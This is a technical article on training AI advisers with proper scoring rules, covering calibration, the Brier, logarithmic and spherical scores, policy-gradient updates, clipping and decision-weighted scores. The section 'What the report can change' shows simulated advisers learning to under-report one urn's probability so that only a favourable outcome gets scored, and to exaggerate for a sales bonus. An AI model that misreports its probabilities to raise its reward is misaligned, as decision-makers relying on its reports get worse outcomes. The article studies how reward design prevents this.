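# Training AI advisers to report calibrated probabilities with scoring-rule rewards

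## The adviser, the decision-maker and the score

An AI adviser examines evidence and reports a probability, which a decision-maker, either a person or another system, uses to decide what to do. A clinic might use an adviser to estimate the chance that a treatment works, and a lender might use one to estimate the chance that a borrower repays. Developers can train an adviser by reinforcement learning. The adviser produces many reports, a formula called a scoring rule turns each report and the outcome that followed into a reward, and the training procedure makes well-rewarded reports more likely. A good scoring rule gives the highest reward, on average, for reporting the probability that the evidence supports. This guarantee holds as long as the decision-maker's choice doesn't influence the reward, but it can fail badly if it does.

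The ideas behind this training method are much older than their combination. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what became the best-known scoring rule while working on rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of training methods that he named REINFORCE. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast what would follow from each available choice. His article on them appeared in 1999, but in *My Best Idea* (2026) he dates his first posting of the idea to 25 April 1996. Scoring rules were adopted late in language model training, where Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, still found little use of them.

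### The urn problem

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, built a simulation simple enough to follow by hand. An urn is either good or bad, and nobody can tell which from the outside. In a good urn 2/3 of the balls are red, in a bad one 1/3. The adviser draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, and that colour is its evidence. It then reports a probability that the urn is good. The decision-maker, who hopes for a good urn, compares the reports for the two urns on offer and picks one. This action brings the outcome to light, namely the type of the chosen urn, and the scoring rule turns report and outcome into the adviser's reward. Fresh urns replace the old ones and the next round begins. (Wang and Pfeiffer write "agent" for the adviser and "principal" for the decision-maker.)

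Suppose good and bad urns are equally common, so that the prior probability of a good urn is 0.5, and the adviser draws one red ball. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability that follows from the prior and the evidence together:

$$\frac{0.5 \times \frac{2}{3}}{0.5 \times \frac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{3}} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The calculation for several draws is easier in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is 1/2 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. A red ball is twice as likely to come from a good urn as from a bad one, so each red ball doubles the odds, which adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the log-odds. Each blue ball subtracts the same amount, so a red and a blue cancel. Two red balls raise the adviser's probability from 1/2 to 4/5, and three raise it to 8/9.

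This makes the urn problem a good test bed. Wang and Pfeiffer's adviser is a very simple learner that adds up the number of red balls, the number of blue balls and the log-odds of the prior, each multiplied by a learned weight. For one urn the correct weights are $\ln 2$, $-\ln 2$ and 1. (The weight on the prior matters because Wang and Pfeiffer draw a new prior at random each round instead of keeping it at 0.5.) So the adviser can report the exact posterior. If it ends up reporting something else, the reward or the learning procedure must be at fault, and an experimenter can measure the error by comparing the report with Bayes' rule, which isn't possible with an election forecast.

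### Scoring rules and strict properness

A scoring rule is a function $S(q, y)$ of the reported probability $q$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Half the literature treats the result as a penalty to keep low. For training it is handier to flip the sign and maximise a reward, and the Brier score then becomes

$$S(q, y) = -(q - y)^2,$$

minus the squared distance between report and outcome. (Brier himself added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are penalties between 0 and 2, exactly double the modern ones.)

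What bothered Brier about the verification schemes of his day was that a forecaster could do well by studying the scheme instead of the weather. The forecaster would hedge, or "play the system", and put down something other than what he thought would happen. A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than the reporter's true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes three lines. Let $p$ be the true probability. Then

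$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[S(q,y)] &= -p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 \\
&= -q^2 + 2pq - p \\
&= -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p).
\end{aligned}$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on the report. The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the reporter loses the square of the difference between its report and $p$.

A score can look just as reasonable and still lack this property. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) gives the absolute error, $|y - q|$, as an example of an improper score. With one red ball on the table and a posterior of 2/3, the expected penalties are as follows.

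| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 0.9 | 0.277 | 0.367 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Expected squared error is lowest when the adviser reports the posterior probability. Expected absolute error keeps falling as the reported probability rises to 1, so an adviser trained on it would learn to report that every urn with a red ball is certainly good.

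Some scores are proper but not strictly proper. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists the zero-one score, which checks only whether the report fell on the right side of one half. The true probability does as well as any other report, but 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same score, so training does not favour either. The usual reward in language-model training, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, is worse. *SanSi* (2026) points out that if the model samples its answer, the expected reward is the probability the model put on the correct option. Putting all the probability on one option maximises that reward, so training improves the answer but leaves the probability meaningless.

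The most important strictly proper alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces it to I. J. Good's work of 1952. The same review credits McCarthy (1956) with a general characterisation of proper rules for finitely many outcomes, and Savage (1971) with making them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Because of that interest in subjective probability, "true probability" in this literature usually means the reporter's own belief, which can mislead in the context of AI. For a trained adviser, the mathematics can be read more plainly as saying that the best report is the fraction of good urns among all the rounds in which the adviser sees the same evidence.

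*AlphaBet* (2026), a method for training language models to forecast events, distinguishes an information gap from a reporting gap. The information gap is the difference between what the full evidence supports and what the adviser's evidence supports, and the reporting gap is the difference between what the adviser's evidence supports and what it reports. Suppose someone draws one red ball and two blue ones from the urn, and the adviser sees only the red. The full evidence supports 1/3, but the adviser reports 2/3, which is exactly right for what it saw, so the information gap is large and there is no reporting gap. Strict properness takes the evidence as given and closes only the reporting gap, so a well-trained adviser can still be far off because it read the wrong documents.

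### Calibration and informativeness

An adviser is calibrated if, among all the events to which it gives probability $p$, a fraction $p$ happen. Calibration alone does not make an adviser useful, although people often treat it as the whole goal. An adviser that never looks at the balls and reports 0.5 for every urn is perfectly calibrated, because half of the urns are good, but a decision-maker who relies on it would do as well by tossing a coin. The adviser's reports are uninformative because they do not separate the good urns from the bad.

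The last line of the proof for the Brier score makes the distinction exact. Collect all the rounds in which the adviser reported $q$, and let $p$ be the fraction of good urns among them. The average penalty in that group is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The first part measures miscalibration. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when the reports are calibrated, and it shrinks only if the adviser sorts the urns into groups that are mostly good or mostly bad. Three advisers that use Bayes' rule correctly show the effect, all of them with zero calibration error:

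- With no ball, the adviser always reports 0.5 and pays an average penalty of 0.25.
- With one ball, it reports 2/3 or 1/3 and pays 0.222.
- With three balls, it reports 8/9, 2/3, 1/3 or 1/9 and pays 0.181.

Even a single ball helps the decision-maker. If the adviser draws it from one of the two urns, a decision-maker who chooses that urn when the ball is red and the other when it is blue will get a good urn 7 times in 12 instead of 6.

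Brier made the same point with ten actual rain forecasts. It rained three times. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have matched the frequency of rain perfectly and scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. He added that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1. But an adviser can't make its forecasts more useful by exaggerating, because the miscalibration term penalizes any probability more extreme than the evidence supports.

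Measures of calibration alone capture none of this. The most common is expected calibration error, which sorts reports into bins and averages the gap between the mean report and the observed frequency in each bin. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists this error for its models but bases all comparisons on proper scores, because after calibration even a predictor that always gives the base rate has an error of zero.

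### How a policy gradient trains the adviser

Policy-gradient methods use rewards to improve the adviser's policy, which is its rule for producing reports. The policy must involve some chance, so that the same evidence can lead to slightly different reports. The method samples a report, scores it, and shifts the policy towards that report if the reward was good or away from it if the reward was poor. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulation, the weights produce a central value in log-odds, and the adviser draws its report from a bell curve around that value. Training then adjusts the weights slightly according to the score. Williams proved that, on average, updates of this kind point in a direction that increases the expected reward. The learner needs only the rewards, not a model of the urns or the scoring rule.

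Whether a reward counts as good or poor depends on the baseline, a number subtracted from the reward before the update. Suppose the adviser has drawn a red ball and its reports still centre on 0.5. It samples 0.6, and the urn turns out to be good, so the Brier reward is $-0.16$. Without a baseline, this negative reward would push the adviser away from 0.6, although 0.6 was an improvement. A sample of 0.4 would have earned $-0.36$ and a stronger push in the opposite direction. Over thousands of rounds the pushes average out correctly, but each one is mostly noise. With a baseline of $-0.25$, the remaining reward (the advantage) is $+0.09$ for 0.6 and $-0.11$ for 0.4, so both updates raise the adviser's reports. When the urn turns out to be bad, both updates lower them. After a red ball, good urns outnumber bad ones two to one, so the reports drift up and settle near 2/3.

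The baseline may depend on the evidence but not on the report the adviser sampled, because otherwise it can change the average direction of the update as well as reduce the noise. Williams acknowledged that his theorem gave no way to choose among baselines that meet this condition. He reported only the general belief that comparing each reward with a running average of past rewards works better than using no baseline.

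The same principle applies to a language model, whose sampled output is a text, perhaps a page of reasoning that ends in "67%". *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the standard objective as training the model to output samples that have high reward on average.

Sampling is unnecessary if the urn's type is known at the end of the round, because the Brier score is then a smooth function of the report and calculus shows which way to move each weight. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) uses this direct method because, with known labels, it reaches the same optimum without the sampling noise. *SanSi* trained its model with a supervised loss and with reinforcement learning, using three random seeds. For each seed, the two versions differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point, and reinforcement learning gave the lower calibration error (0.093 against 0.099 in the closest pair, 0.071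 against 0.100 in the widest). Three seeds are weak evidence that reinforcement learning gives better calibration, but they suggest that sampling does little harm to accuracy or calibration.

Other settings require sampling. When a language model reasons in words before it states a number, that number is not a differentiable function of the model's weights. Sampling is also needed when only the action taken has a visible result, which is often the case. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of a message routed to one department. The result shows whether that department was the right one, but if it was not, the result doesn't show which department would have been.

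### What the report can change

The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper varies the report $q$ while holding everything else fixed. Whether this is realistic depends on what happens between the report and the reward.

Sometimes the adviser's report has no effect on what anyone observes. A weather forecast doesn't change whether it rains, and the bureau checks every forecast against the actual weather. The equivalent in the urn problem is a decision-maker who opens both urns at the end of each round, so that both reports are scored. In these cases the adviser can do no better than to report its posterior. The remaining difficulties are technical, such as choosing a strictly proper rule and getting a usable gradient despite the noise.

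In the second case, the decision-maker opens only the urn with the higher report, so the adviser's reports determine which outcome is observed. Wang and Pfeiffer reward the adviser for its improvement on the prior, measured by the logarithmic score. Suppose urn A has a prior of 0.5 and the adviser has drawn a red ball from it, so its posterior is 2/3, while urn B has a prior of 0.7 and no draw. If the adviser reports accurately, the decision-maker opens B, and the adviser earns zero because it knows nothing about B beyond the prior. If it reports 0.6 for B, the decision-maker opens A, and the adviser earns an expected 0.057. It isn't penalized for the false report because nobody opens B. The decision-maker, however, has a 67% chance of a good urn instead of 70%. Some of Wang and Pfeiffer's simulated advisers came to underreport in this way, though most ended up reporting accurately.

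In the third case, the adviser gains something from its report besides the score. Suppose again that there is a single urn whose type is always revealed, but the decision-maker buys it only if the report is at least 0.7, and the adviser receives a small bonus for each sale. After one red ball, the posterior is 2/3. Raising the report to 0.7 worsens the adviser's expected Brier score by $(0.7 - 0.667)^2$, or about 0.001, so the adviser gains by exaggerating if the bonus is larger than that.

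## Choosing the scoring rule

If the report doesn't affect which outcomes anyone sees, the best report under every strictly proper rule is the posterior. Real advisers fall short of it because they have limited capacity, training stops early, and evidence can take substantial resources to collect. The choice of rule determines which of the remaining errors lose the most reward and how much the adviser gains by collecting evidence.

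### Three strictly proper scores

The Brier and logarithmic scores have a less familiar relative, the spherical score, which takes the probability that the report gave to the actual outcome and divides it by the length of the vector $(q, 1-q)$. Written as rewards, the three are:

| Score | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | $-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ |
| Logarithmic | $\ln q$ | $\ln(1-q)$ |
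| Spherical | $\dfrac{q}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}}$ | $\dfrac{1-q}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}}$ |

If the true probability is 0.7, an adviser that reports something higher loses the following amounts on average, compared with reporting 0.7:

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.033 |
| 0.99 | 0.084 | 0.778 | 0.059 |

Losses can be compared only within a column, because multiplying a score by a constant changes the numbers without changing the best report. Raising the report from 0.8 to 0.99 multiplies the loss by about 8 under the Brier score, 6 under the spherical score and 28 under the logarithmic score. For a report of 1, the loss would be 0.090 under the Brier score, 0.062 under the spherical score and infinite under the logarithmic score.

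The scores also differ in how they treat errors on either side of the truth. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting either 0.6 or 0.8 raises the expected penalty by 0.010 under the Brier score. The logarithmic score penalises 0.6 less than 0.8 (0.022 against 0.028), while the spherical score penalises it more (0.013 against 0.010). So an adviser that can't report exactly 0.7 will drift towards the middle under the logarithmic score and towards the extremes under the spherical score.

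Developers can exploit this. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, describe a family of rewards that range from leaning towards overconfidence to leaning towards underconfidence. One of them gives $q$ for a correct answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. If the true probability is 0.7, overstating it by 0.1 lowers the expected reward by 0.022, while understating it by 0.1 lowers the expected reward by 0.014. The language models they trained with these rewards tended to show the expected biases relative to one another.

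### The convex function behind each score

All of these differences come from one function. Write $G(p)$ for the expected score of an adviser that reports the true probability $p$. For the Brier score it is $-p(1-p)$, a shallow bowl that is 0 at both ends and $-0.25$ in the middle. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, states the general theorem, which goes back to McCarthy and Savage: a rule is proper if and only if there is a convex function $G$, meaning one that curves upwards or runs straight, such that

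$$S(q,y) = G(q) + G'(q)\,(y-q).$$

The right-hand side is the tangent to $G$ at the report $q$, read off at $y = 0$ or $y = 1$. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is the height of the same tangent at $p$. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so no report can earn more than $G(p)$, and the honest report earns exactly that. The gap between curve and tangent is the expected loss from misreporting:

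$$D_G(p,q) = G(p) - G(q) - G'(q)\,(p-q).$$

This loss is the Bregman divergence of $G$. For the Brier score, it equals $(p-q)^2$. For the logarithmic score, where $G(p) = p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, it is the relative entropy from information theory. If $G$ has no straight stretches, the loss is positive for every wrong report, so the rule is strictly proper.

The theorem can also be used to construct scoring rules. For example, $G(q) = q^2$ gives $2qy - q^2$, which is the Brier reward plus $y^2$, a term the adviser cannot influence.

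The loss from a small error depends on the curvature of $G$, its second derivative. If the report misses $p$ by a small amount $e$, the loss is about $\tfrac{1}{2}G''(p)\,e^2$. For the Brier score, $G''$ is 2 everywhere. For the logarithmic score, it is $1/(q(1-q))$, which is 4 at 0.5 and 101 at 0.99. For the spherical score, it falls from 2.8 in the middle to 1 at the ends. Under the logarithmic score, reporting 0.51 instead of 0.50 loses 0.0002, while reporting 0.99 instead of 0.98 loses 0.0039, about twenty times as much. That is reasonable if the chance of failure matters, since the second error halves the reported chance of failure from 2% to 1%. Under the Brier score, both errors lose 0.0001.

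### Large gradients near 0 and 1

The same curvature scales the training signal, because the derivative of the reward with respect to the report $q$ is $G''(q)(y-q)$. Suppose an adviser reports 0.99 for events that happen 99 times in 100. The Brier score gives a gradient of $+0.02$ when the event happens and $-1.98$ when it doesn't, while the logarithmic score gives $+1.01$ and $-100$. Both gradients average to zero, as they should at the correct report, but under the logarithmic score the effect of a short training run depends heavily on whether it includes one of the rare events that don't happen.

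How much harm this does depends on how the developer computes the gradient. If the adviser produces its report in log-odds and the trainer can differentiate the score directly, the chain rule adds a factor of $q(1-q)$. This cancels the $q(1-q)$ in the denominator of the logarithmic score's gradient and leaves $y-q$, which never exceeds 1 in size. The Brier score causes trouble here instead, because its gradient almost vanishes when the adviser is confidently wrong. If the adviser reports 0.99 for an event that doesn't happen, the Brier gradient is 0.02 in size, compared with 0.99 for the logarithmic score.

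This cancellation does not occur when a language model writes its probability as text. The size of each update then depends on the reward itself, and the logarithmic reward for a failure is $-6.9$ if the model wrote "99.9%" and minus infinity if it wrote "100%". One such sample can outweigh all the others in its batch.

Developers who still want the logarithmic score usually clip it, and Tan and colleagues cite a recent example from language model training. The two ways of clipping it affect properness differently.

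The first is to clip the report, so that the scoring program treats anything above 0.99 as 0.99 and anything below 0.01 as 0.01 before it applies the logarithm. The rule stays proper, but it is no longer strictly proper near the ends. If the true probability is 0.999, every report from 0.99 to 1 earns the same expected score, so the adviser never learns to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a thousand.

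The second option is to leave the report alone and put a floor under the reward, say at $\ln 0.01 \approx -4.6$. This makes the scoring rule improper, so it is not equivalent to the first option. Above 0.99, raising the report no longer lowers the reward if the event doesn't happen, but it still slightly increases the reward if the event does. If the true probability is 0.98, the expected reward is $-0.098$ for the honest report and $-0.092$ for a report of 1. From a true probability of about 0.973 upwards, the adviser maximizes its expected reward by reporting 1.

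The Brier score stays between $-1$ and 0, so it needs no clipping. Damani and colleagues add that when training also rewards correct answers, an unbounded penalty can outweigh the bonus for being right, which is another reason to prefer a bounded score.

### What a score means to a decision-maker

A clinic can learn little from a squared error of 0.04. The score is easier to interpret when it represents the harm from bad decisions.

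Someone deciding whether to act, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient or send her home, can make two mistakes. Let the loss from acting needlessly be $c$ and the loss from failing to act when action was needed be $1-c$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. If the probability of the event is $p$, the expected loss is $c(1-p)$ from acting and $(1-c)p$ from not acting. Acting has the lower expected loss exactly when $p > c$, so $c$ is also the probability above which this person should act. A clinic that orders a biopsy whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% treats a needless biopsy as one nineteenth as bad as a missed cancer.

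Now suppose that the adviser's report $q$ may go to anyone, with all thresholds equally likely. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above $q$ has wrongly failed to act. If it doesn't, everyone with a threshold below $q$ has acted needlessly. The average costs in the two cases are

$$\int_q^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-q)^2}{2}, \qquad \int_0^q c\,dc = \frac{q^2}{2}.$$

These are half the Brier penalties, so the Brier score is twice the average cost to a decision-maker picked at random. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) has the same factor of one half. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) omits it, which doesn't affect any comparison between advisers.

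Other proper scores weight the thresholds differently. For a weight function $w(c)$ that is never negative, the rewards are

$$S(q,1) = -\int_q^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc, \qquad S(q,0) = -\int_0^q c\,w(c)\,dc.$$

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) states that every such mixture is a proper score, and that every sufficiently regular proper score for a yes/no event is such a mixture, apart from terms that the report can't change. The weight $w(c)$ is the curvature $G''(c)$, which is 2 for the Brier score and $1/(c(1-c))$ for the logarithmic score. Flores and colleagues trace the formula to Shuford and colleagues in 1966, and its interpretation in terms of decisions to Schervish in 1989.

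This also explains the table of losses. When the truth is 0.7 and the report is 0.99, only people with thresholds between the two decide wrongly. A person with threshold $c$ loses $c - 0.7$, so someone with a threshold of 0.98 loses 0.28. The Brier score gives that person a weight of 2 and the logarithmic score gives them a weight of 51, which is why the logarithmic loss is so large. The heavier weight makes sense if some users will act only when they are almost certain, or will take precautions against very small risks. For a lender whose threshold is far from 0 and 1, it mostly adds noise.

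The choice among bounded proper scores matters little for calibration, but it can change which forecasts rank as more informative. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that the calibration error under any bounded proper score is at most a constant times the square root of the calibration error under the Brier score, so if the Brier calibration error goes to zero, the other does too. They also construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts, one of which does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under the spherical score. Both rankings are valid because the two scores represent different populations of decision-makers.

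### Weighting the thresholds of a known decision-maker

The developer often knows roughly who will use the reports, and then equal weights on all decision thresholds are hard to defend. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out that the Brier score counts a threshold of 90% as much as one of 5%, even for a decision-maker who uses only one of them. Assel and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2017 about clinical decisions such as whether to take a lymph node biopsy, for which no doctor would consider most of the possible thresholds.

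Flores and colleagues reply that the average should cover only the plausible thresholds. If these run from 5% to 20%, the weight is constant inside that interval and zero outside it. Integrating with this weight gives a rule that moves any report outside the interval to its nearest end and then applies the Brier score. The leftover constants depend only on the outcome. Clipping reports to between 1% and 99% for the logarithmic score is the same operation, and in effect ignores everyone whose threshold is outside that range.

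An adviser trained this way has no incentive to be accurate outside the interval. It can report 0.3 or 0.9 for the same patient without any loss, since the clinic would order the biopsy either way. If the clinic later raises its threshold to 40%, it can't rely on those reports to decide who needs a biopsy. Adding a small multiple of the ordinary Brier score fixes this, because the sum of a proper score and a strictly proper one is strictly proper. With one tenth of the Brier score added, reporting 0.18 when the true probability is 0.12 adds 0.00396 to the expected loss, and reporting 0.78 when it is 0.72 adds 0.00036. The penalty is eleven times as large for the error that could change the clinic's decision.

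The narrowest choice puts all the weight on a single threshold. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) describes such a spike of weight as one application with one decision to make, and a sum of spikes as a discrete mixture of applications. A single spike gives a poor training signal because, for a given outcome, the score changes only when the report crosses the threshold. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) treats the zero-one score as the special case with the spike at one half. Averaged over many reports, the zero-one score gives accuracy, the share of correct yes/no answers. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, although it is appropriate only if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad.

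The construction extends to decisions with more than two options. Wu shows that if a decision-maker always takes the best action for the reported probability, the payoff is a proper score. For a doctor who can discharge, monitor or operate, the expected payoff of each action is a straight line in the probability. $G$ is the highest of the three lines at each probability, so it bends only where the best action changes. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) credits Johnstone and colleagues with tailoring scores to a known payoff in this way.

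### Rewarding the search for evidence

Now suppose that each ball the adviser draws from the urn reduces its reward by 0.1, much as a developer might penalize a language model for each search. With a prior of 0.5, drawing one ball improves the expected Brier reward from $-0.250$ to $-0.222$. This gain of 0.028 is smaller than the penalty, so the best policy is to draw nothing and report 0.5 every time, which is honest and calibrated but gives no information beyond the prior.

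Multiplying the score by ten also multiplies the value of evidence to the adviser by ten, so there is no best rule if rewards can grow without limit. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) therefore keeps the score within fixed bounds and studies which proper rule makes evidence most valuable to the adviser. That value is the average of $G$ over the possible posteriors minus $G$ at the prior, where $G$ is the expected score of an honest report.

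With scores between 0 and 1, the best $G$ for a single yes/no question is V-shaped, with its point at the prior. Wu proves that the designer needs to know only the prior, not how informative the evidence will be. In the urn problem, this rule gives a score of 1 if the adviser reported the urn's actual type as more likely, and 0 otherwise. The adviser's expected score is 0.5 without a ball and 2/3 with one. The gain of 0.167 is six times the gain under the Brier score, and drawing the ball is now worthwhile.

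This rule puts all its weight on a decision-maker whose threshold equals the prior. That person is exactly undecided beforehand, and so has the most to gain from any evidence. The rule shares the weakness of every single-threshold score, but Wu notes that a slight perturbation makes it strictly proper with almost no loss in the gain. For example, a mix of nine parts V-shaped rule and one part Brier score still gives a gain of 0.153. But Lovén and Tarkoma warn that the curvature of the score also determines how much an adviser loses by exaggerating, so a nearly flat score does little to deter an adviser that has some other reason to exaggerate.

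If the designer doesn't know the prior, the Brier score is a reasonable choice. Wu proves that when the best possible rule would give a gain of $g$, the Brier score gives at least $g^2$, and that no single rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than $32g^2$. In the urn problem, the best rule gives 1/6 and the Brier score gives only the guaranteed minimum of 1/36. The shortfall is most serious when the evidence is weak, because the Brier score may give only 0.0001 where the best rule would give 0.01. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) covers the intermediate case, in which the designer knows only a set of forms that the evidence might take and maximises the gain in the worst of them.

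Adding up separate scores for several questions can greatly weaken the incentive to do research. Suppose an adviser faces $n$ questions and its research settles each with probability $1/n$, so that it typically learns one answer. Averaging the scores over all the questions reduces the reward for that answer by a factor of $n$. Wu instead proposes scoring only the question on which the adviser expects to do best, so that the incentive doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. The problem arose in peer grading, where teachers want students to read each other's work carefully.

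All of this assumes that the adviser maximises its expected reward, but people often don't. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success and receives $100[1-(r-x)^2]$ for reporting $r$, where $x$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The honest report pays 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure, for an expected payment of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 for certain, so a sufficiently cautious analyst reports 0.5. They derive the rules that restore honesty for one standard model of risk aversion, and the best rule for encouraging research again changes only at the prior.

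A policy gradient maximises the expected reward, so a trained adviser has no such caution by default. But a developer can introduce it by accident. Passing the score through a curved function before the update, perhaps to compress large penalties, changes which report is best on average, as the floor under the logarithmic reward did. Adding a constant to the score or multiplying it by a positive constant does not change which report is best.

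### Why absolute error fails

Absolute error, $-|q-y|$, already failed in the urn problem, but a developer might still choose it because it is less sensitive to large misses than the Brier score. Its expected value when the true probability is $p$ is

$$-p(1-q) - (1-p)q = -p + (2p-1)\,q.$$

Suppose the reward is $-|q - y|$, where $q$ is the reported probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is $p$, the expected reward is linear in $q$, so the best report is 1 when $p$ is above one half and 0 when it is below. At $p = 0.7$, a report of 0.7 gets an average reward of $-0.42$, while a report of 1 gets $-0.30$. After training, the reports would show only which outcome the adviser considers more likely.

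Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, a study of models trained to agree with users' wrong answers, suggests in an appendix that developers add this penalty to the reward to prevent inflated confidence, but does not test it. The argument for the penalty is that it is zero when the stated confidence matches the outcome, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. But the model has to state its confidence before anyone knows the outcome. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the average penalty is smallest at a confidence of 100%, so the proposal would encourage inflated confidence.

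Tan and colleagues point to a milder case, a reward proposed by Ma and colleagues in 2026 that uses the absolute difference between the model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. This reward isn't proper either, but smoothing can reduce the distortion. Average absolute error is lowest when the model reports the median of the quantity its confidence is compared with. For a single attempt with a 70% chance of success, the median is 1. For the success rate over eight independent attempts, it is 6/8, or 0.75, which is much closer to the true probability of 0.7. If the difference is squared, the best report is the mean, which is 0.7 in both cases.

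## Computing the gradient: sampling noise, baselines and normalisation

Reporting the posterior earns the highest average reward under a strictly proper score, but training doesn't compute that average. It updates the weights slightly using one sampled report and one outcome at a time. If these updates average out to the gradient of the expected score, the adviser moves towards reporting the posterior. With some common ways of computing the updates, they don't, and the adviser learns to report something else even though the scoring rule is strictly proper.

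### The update for one sampled report

In the urn problem, let $x$ be the adviser's three inputs (the numbers of red and blue balls and the log-odds of the prior) and $\mu$ their weighted sum, with weights $\theta$. The adviser samples a log-odds value $h$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports $q = 1/(1+e^{-h})$. The density of that distribution, $\pi(h)$, is proportional to $\exp(-(h-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2)$.

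Changing a weight moves the whole bell curve, so some values of $h$ come up more often and others less. The score of any particular $h$ stays the same. The derivative of the expected score therefore falls only on the density:

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[S] &= \int \mathbb{E}_y[S(q,y)]\;\nabla_\theta\pi(h)\,dh \\
&= \int \mathbb{E}_y[S(q,y)]\;\pi(h)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi(h)\,dh \\
&= \mathbb{E}\!\left[S(q,y)\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,x\right].
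\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\ln\pi$. This turns the integral back into an average over sampled reports, and a program can estimate such an average by sampling. With a baseline $B$ subtracted from the score, the update for a single round is

$$g = x\,\bigl(S(q,y) - B\bigr)\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma^2},$$

which is the formula Wang and Pfeiffer use. The last factor is positive if the sampled log-odds lay above the mean and negative if they lay below it. The middle factor is the advantage. The factor $x$ restricts the change to inputs that were present, so a round without blue balls leaves the weight on blue balls alone.

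Take one red ball, a prior of 0.5, all weights at zero and $\sigma = 0.5$. The mean is 0, so the reports centre on 0.5. Suppose the adviser samples $h = 0.405$, which is a report of 0.6, and the urn turns out to be good. The logarithmic score is $\ln 0.6 = -0.511$. With a baseline of $\ln 0.5 = -0.693$, the advantage is 0.182, and the update for the weight on red balls is

$$1 \times 0.182 \times \frac{0.405}{0.25} = 0.296.$$

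At a learning rate of 0.1, that weight rises from 0 to 0.030, a small step towards its correct value of 0.693. If the urn had been bad, the advantage would have been $-0.223$ and the update $-0.362$.

Averaged over all samples and both outcomes, the update is $2/3 - 1/2$, or 0.167. The standard deviation of a single update is about 0.9, more than five times the average, and would be about 1.8 without the baseline. Because of this noise, training averages updates over many rounds. Wang and Pfeiffer use a batch of stored past rounds. The stored reports came from older weights, so the average direction is right for a slightly earlier version of the adviser, but this matters little if the weights change slowly.

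### What the noise does to the report

The random variation in the reports shifts the optimum slightly. What follows is a derivation from the update rule, not a published finding.

Under the logarithmic score, the derivative of the expected score with respect to the log-odds is $p - q$, where $p$ is the posterior. Training averages this over the noise and comes to rest where the average is zero, which means

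$$\mathbb{E}[q] = p.$$

The average report matches the posterior, but the report at the mean of the bell curve does not, because the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities flattens towards the ends. Above one half, a sample one unit above the mean raises the report by less than a sample one unit below the mean lowers it. The mean therefore has to be higher than the log-odds of $p$ for the average report to equal $p$. With $\sigma = 1$ and a posterior of 0.667, the mean settles at log-odds of 0.835 instead of 0.693. If the developer then turns off the noise and uses the report at the mean, the adviser reports about 0.70.

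The same problem is worse under the Brier score. For small noise, the shift in log-odds is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2(2p-1)$ under the logarithmic score and three times that under the Brier score, because a more extreme mean also reduces the scatter of the reports, which the Brier score penalises. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the general principle in its description of Laya, an open decision model whose training adds normal noise to the log-odds in a similar way. On average, such training follows the gradient of the noise-smoothed score.

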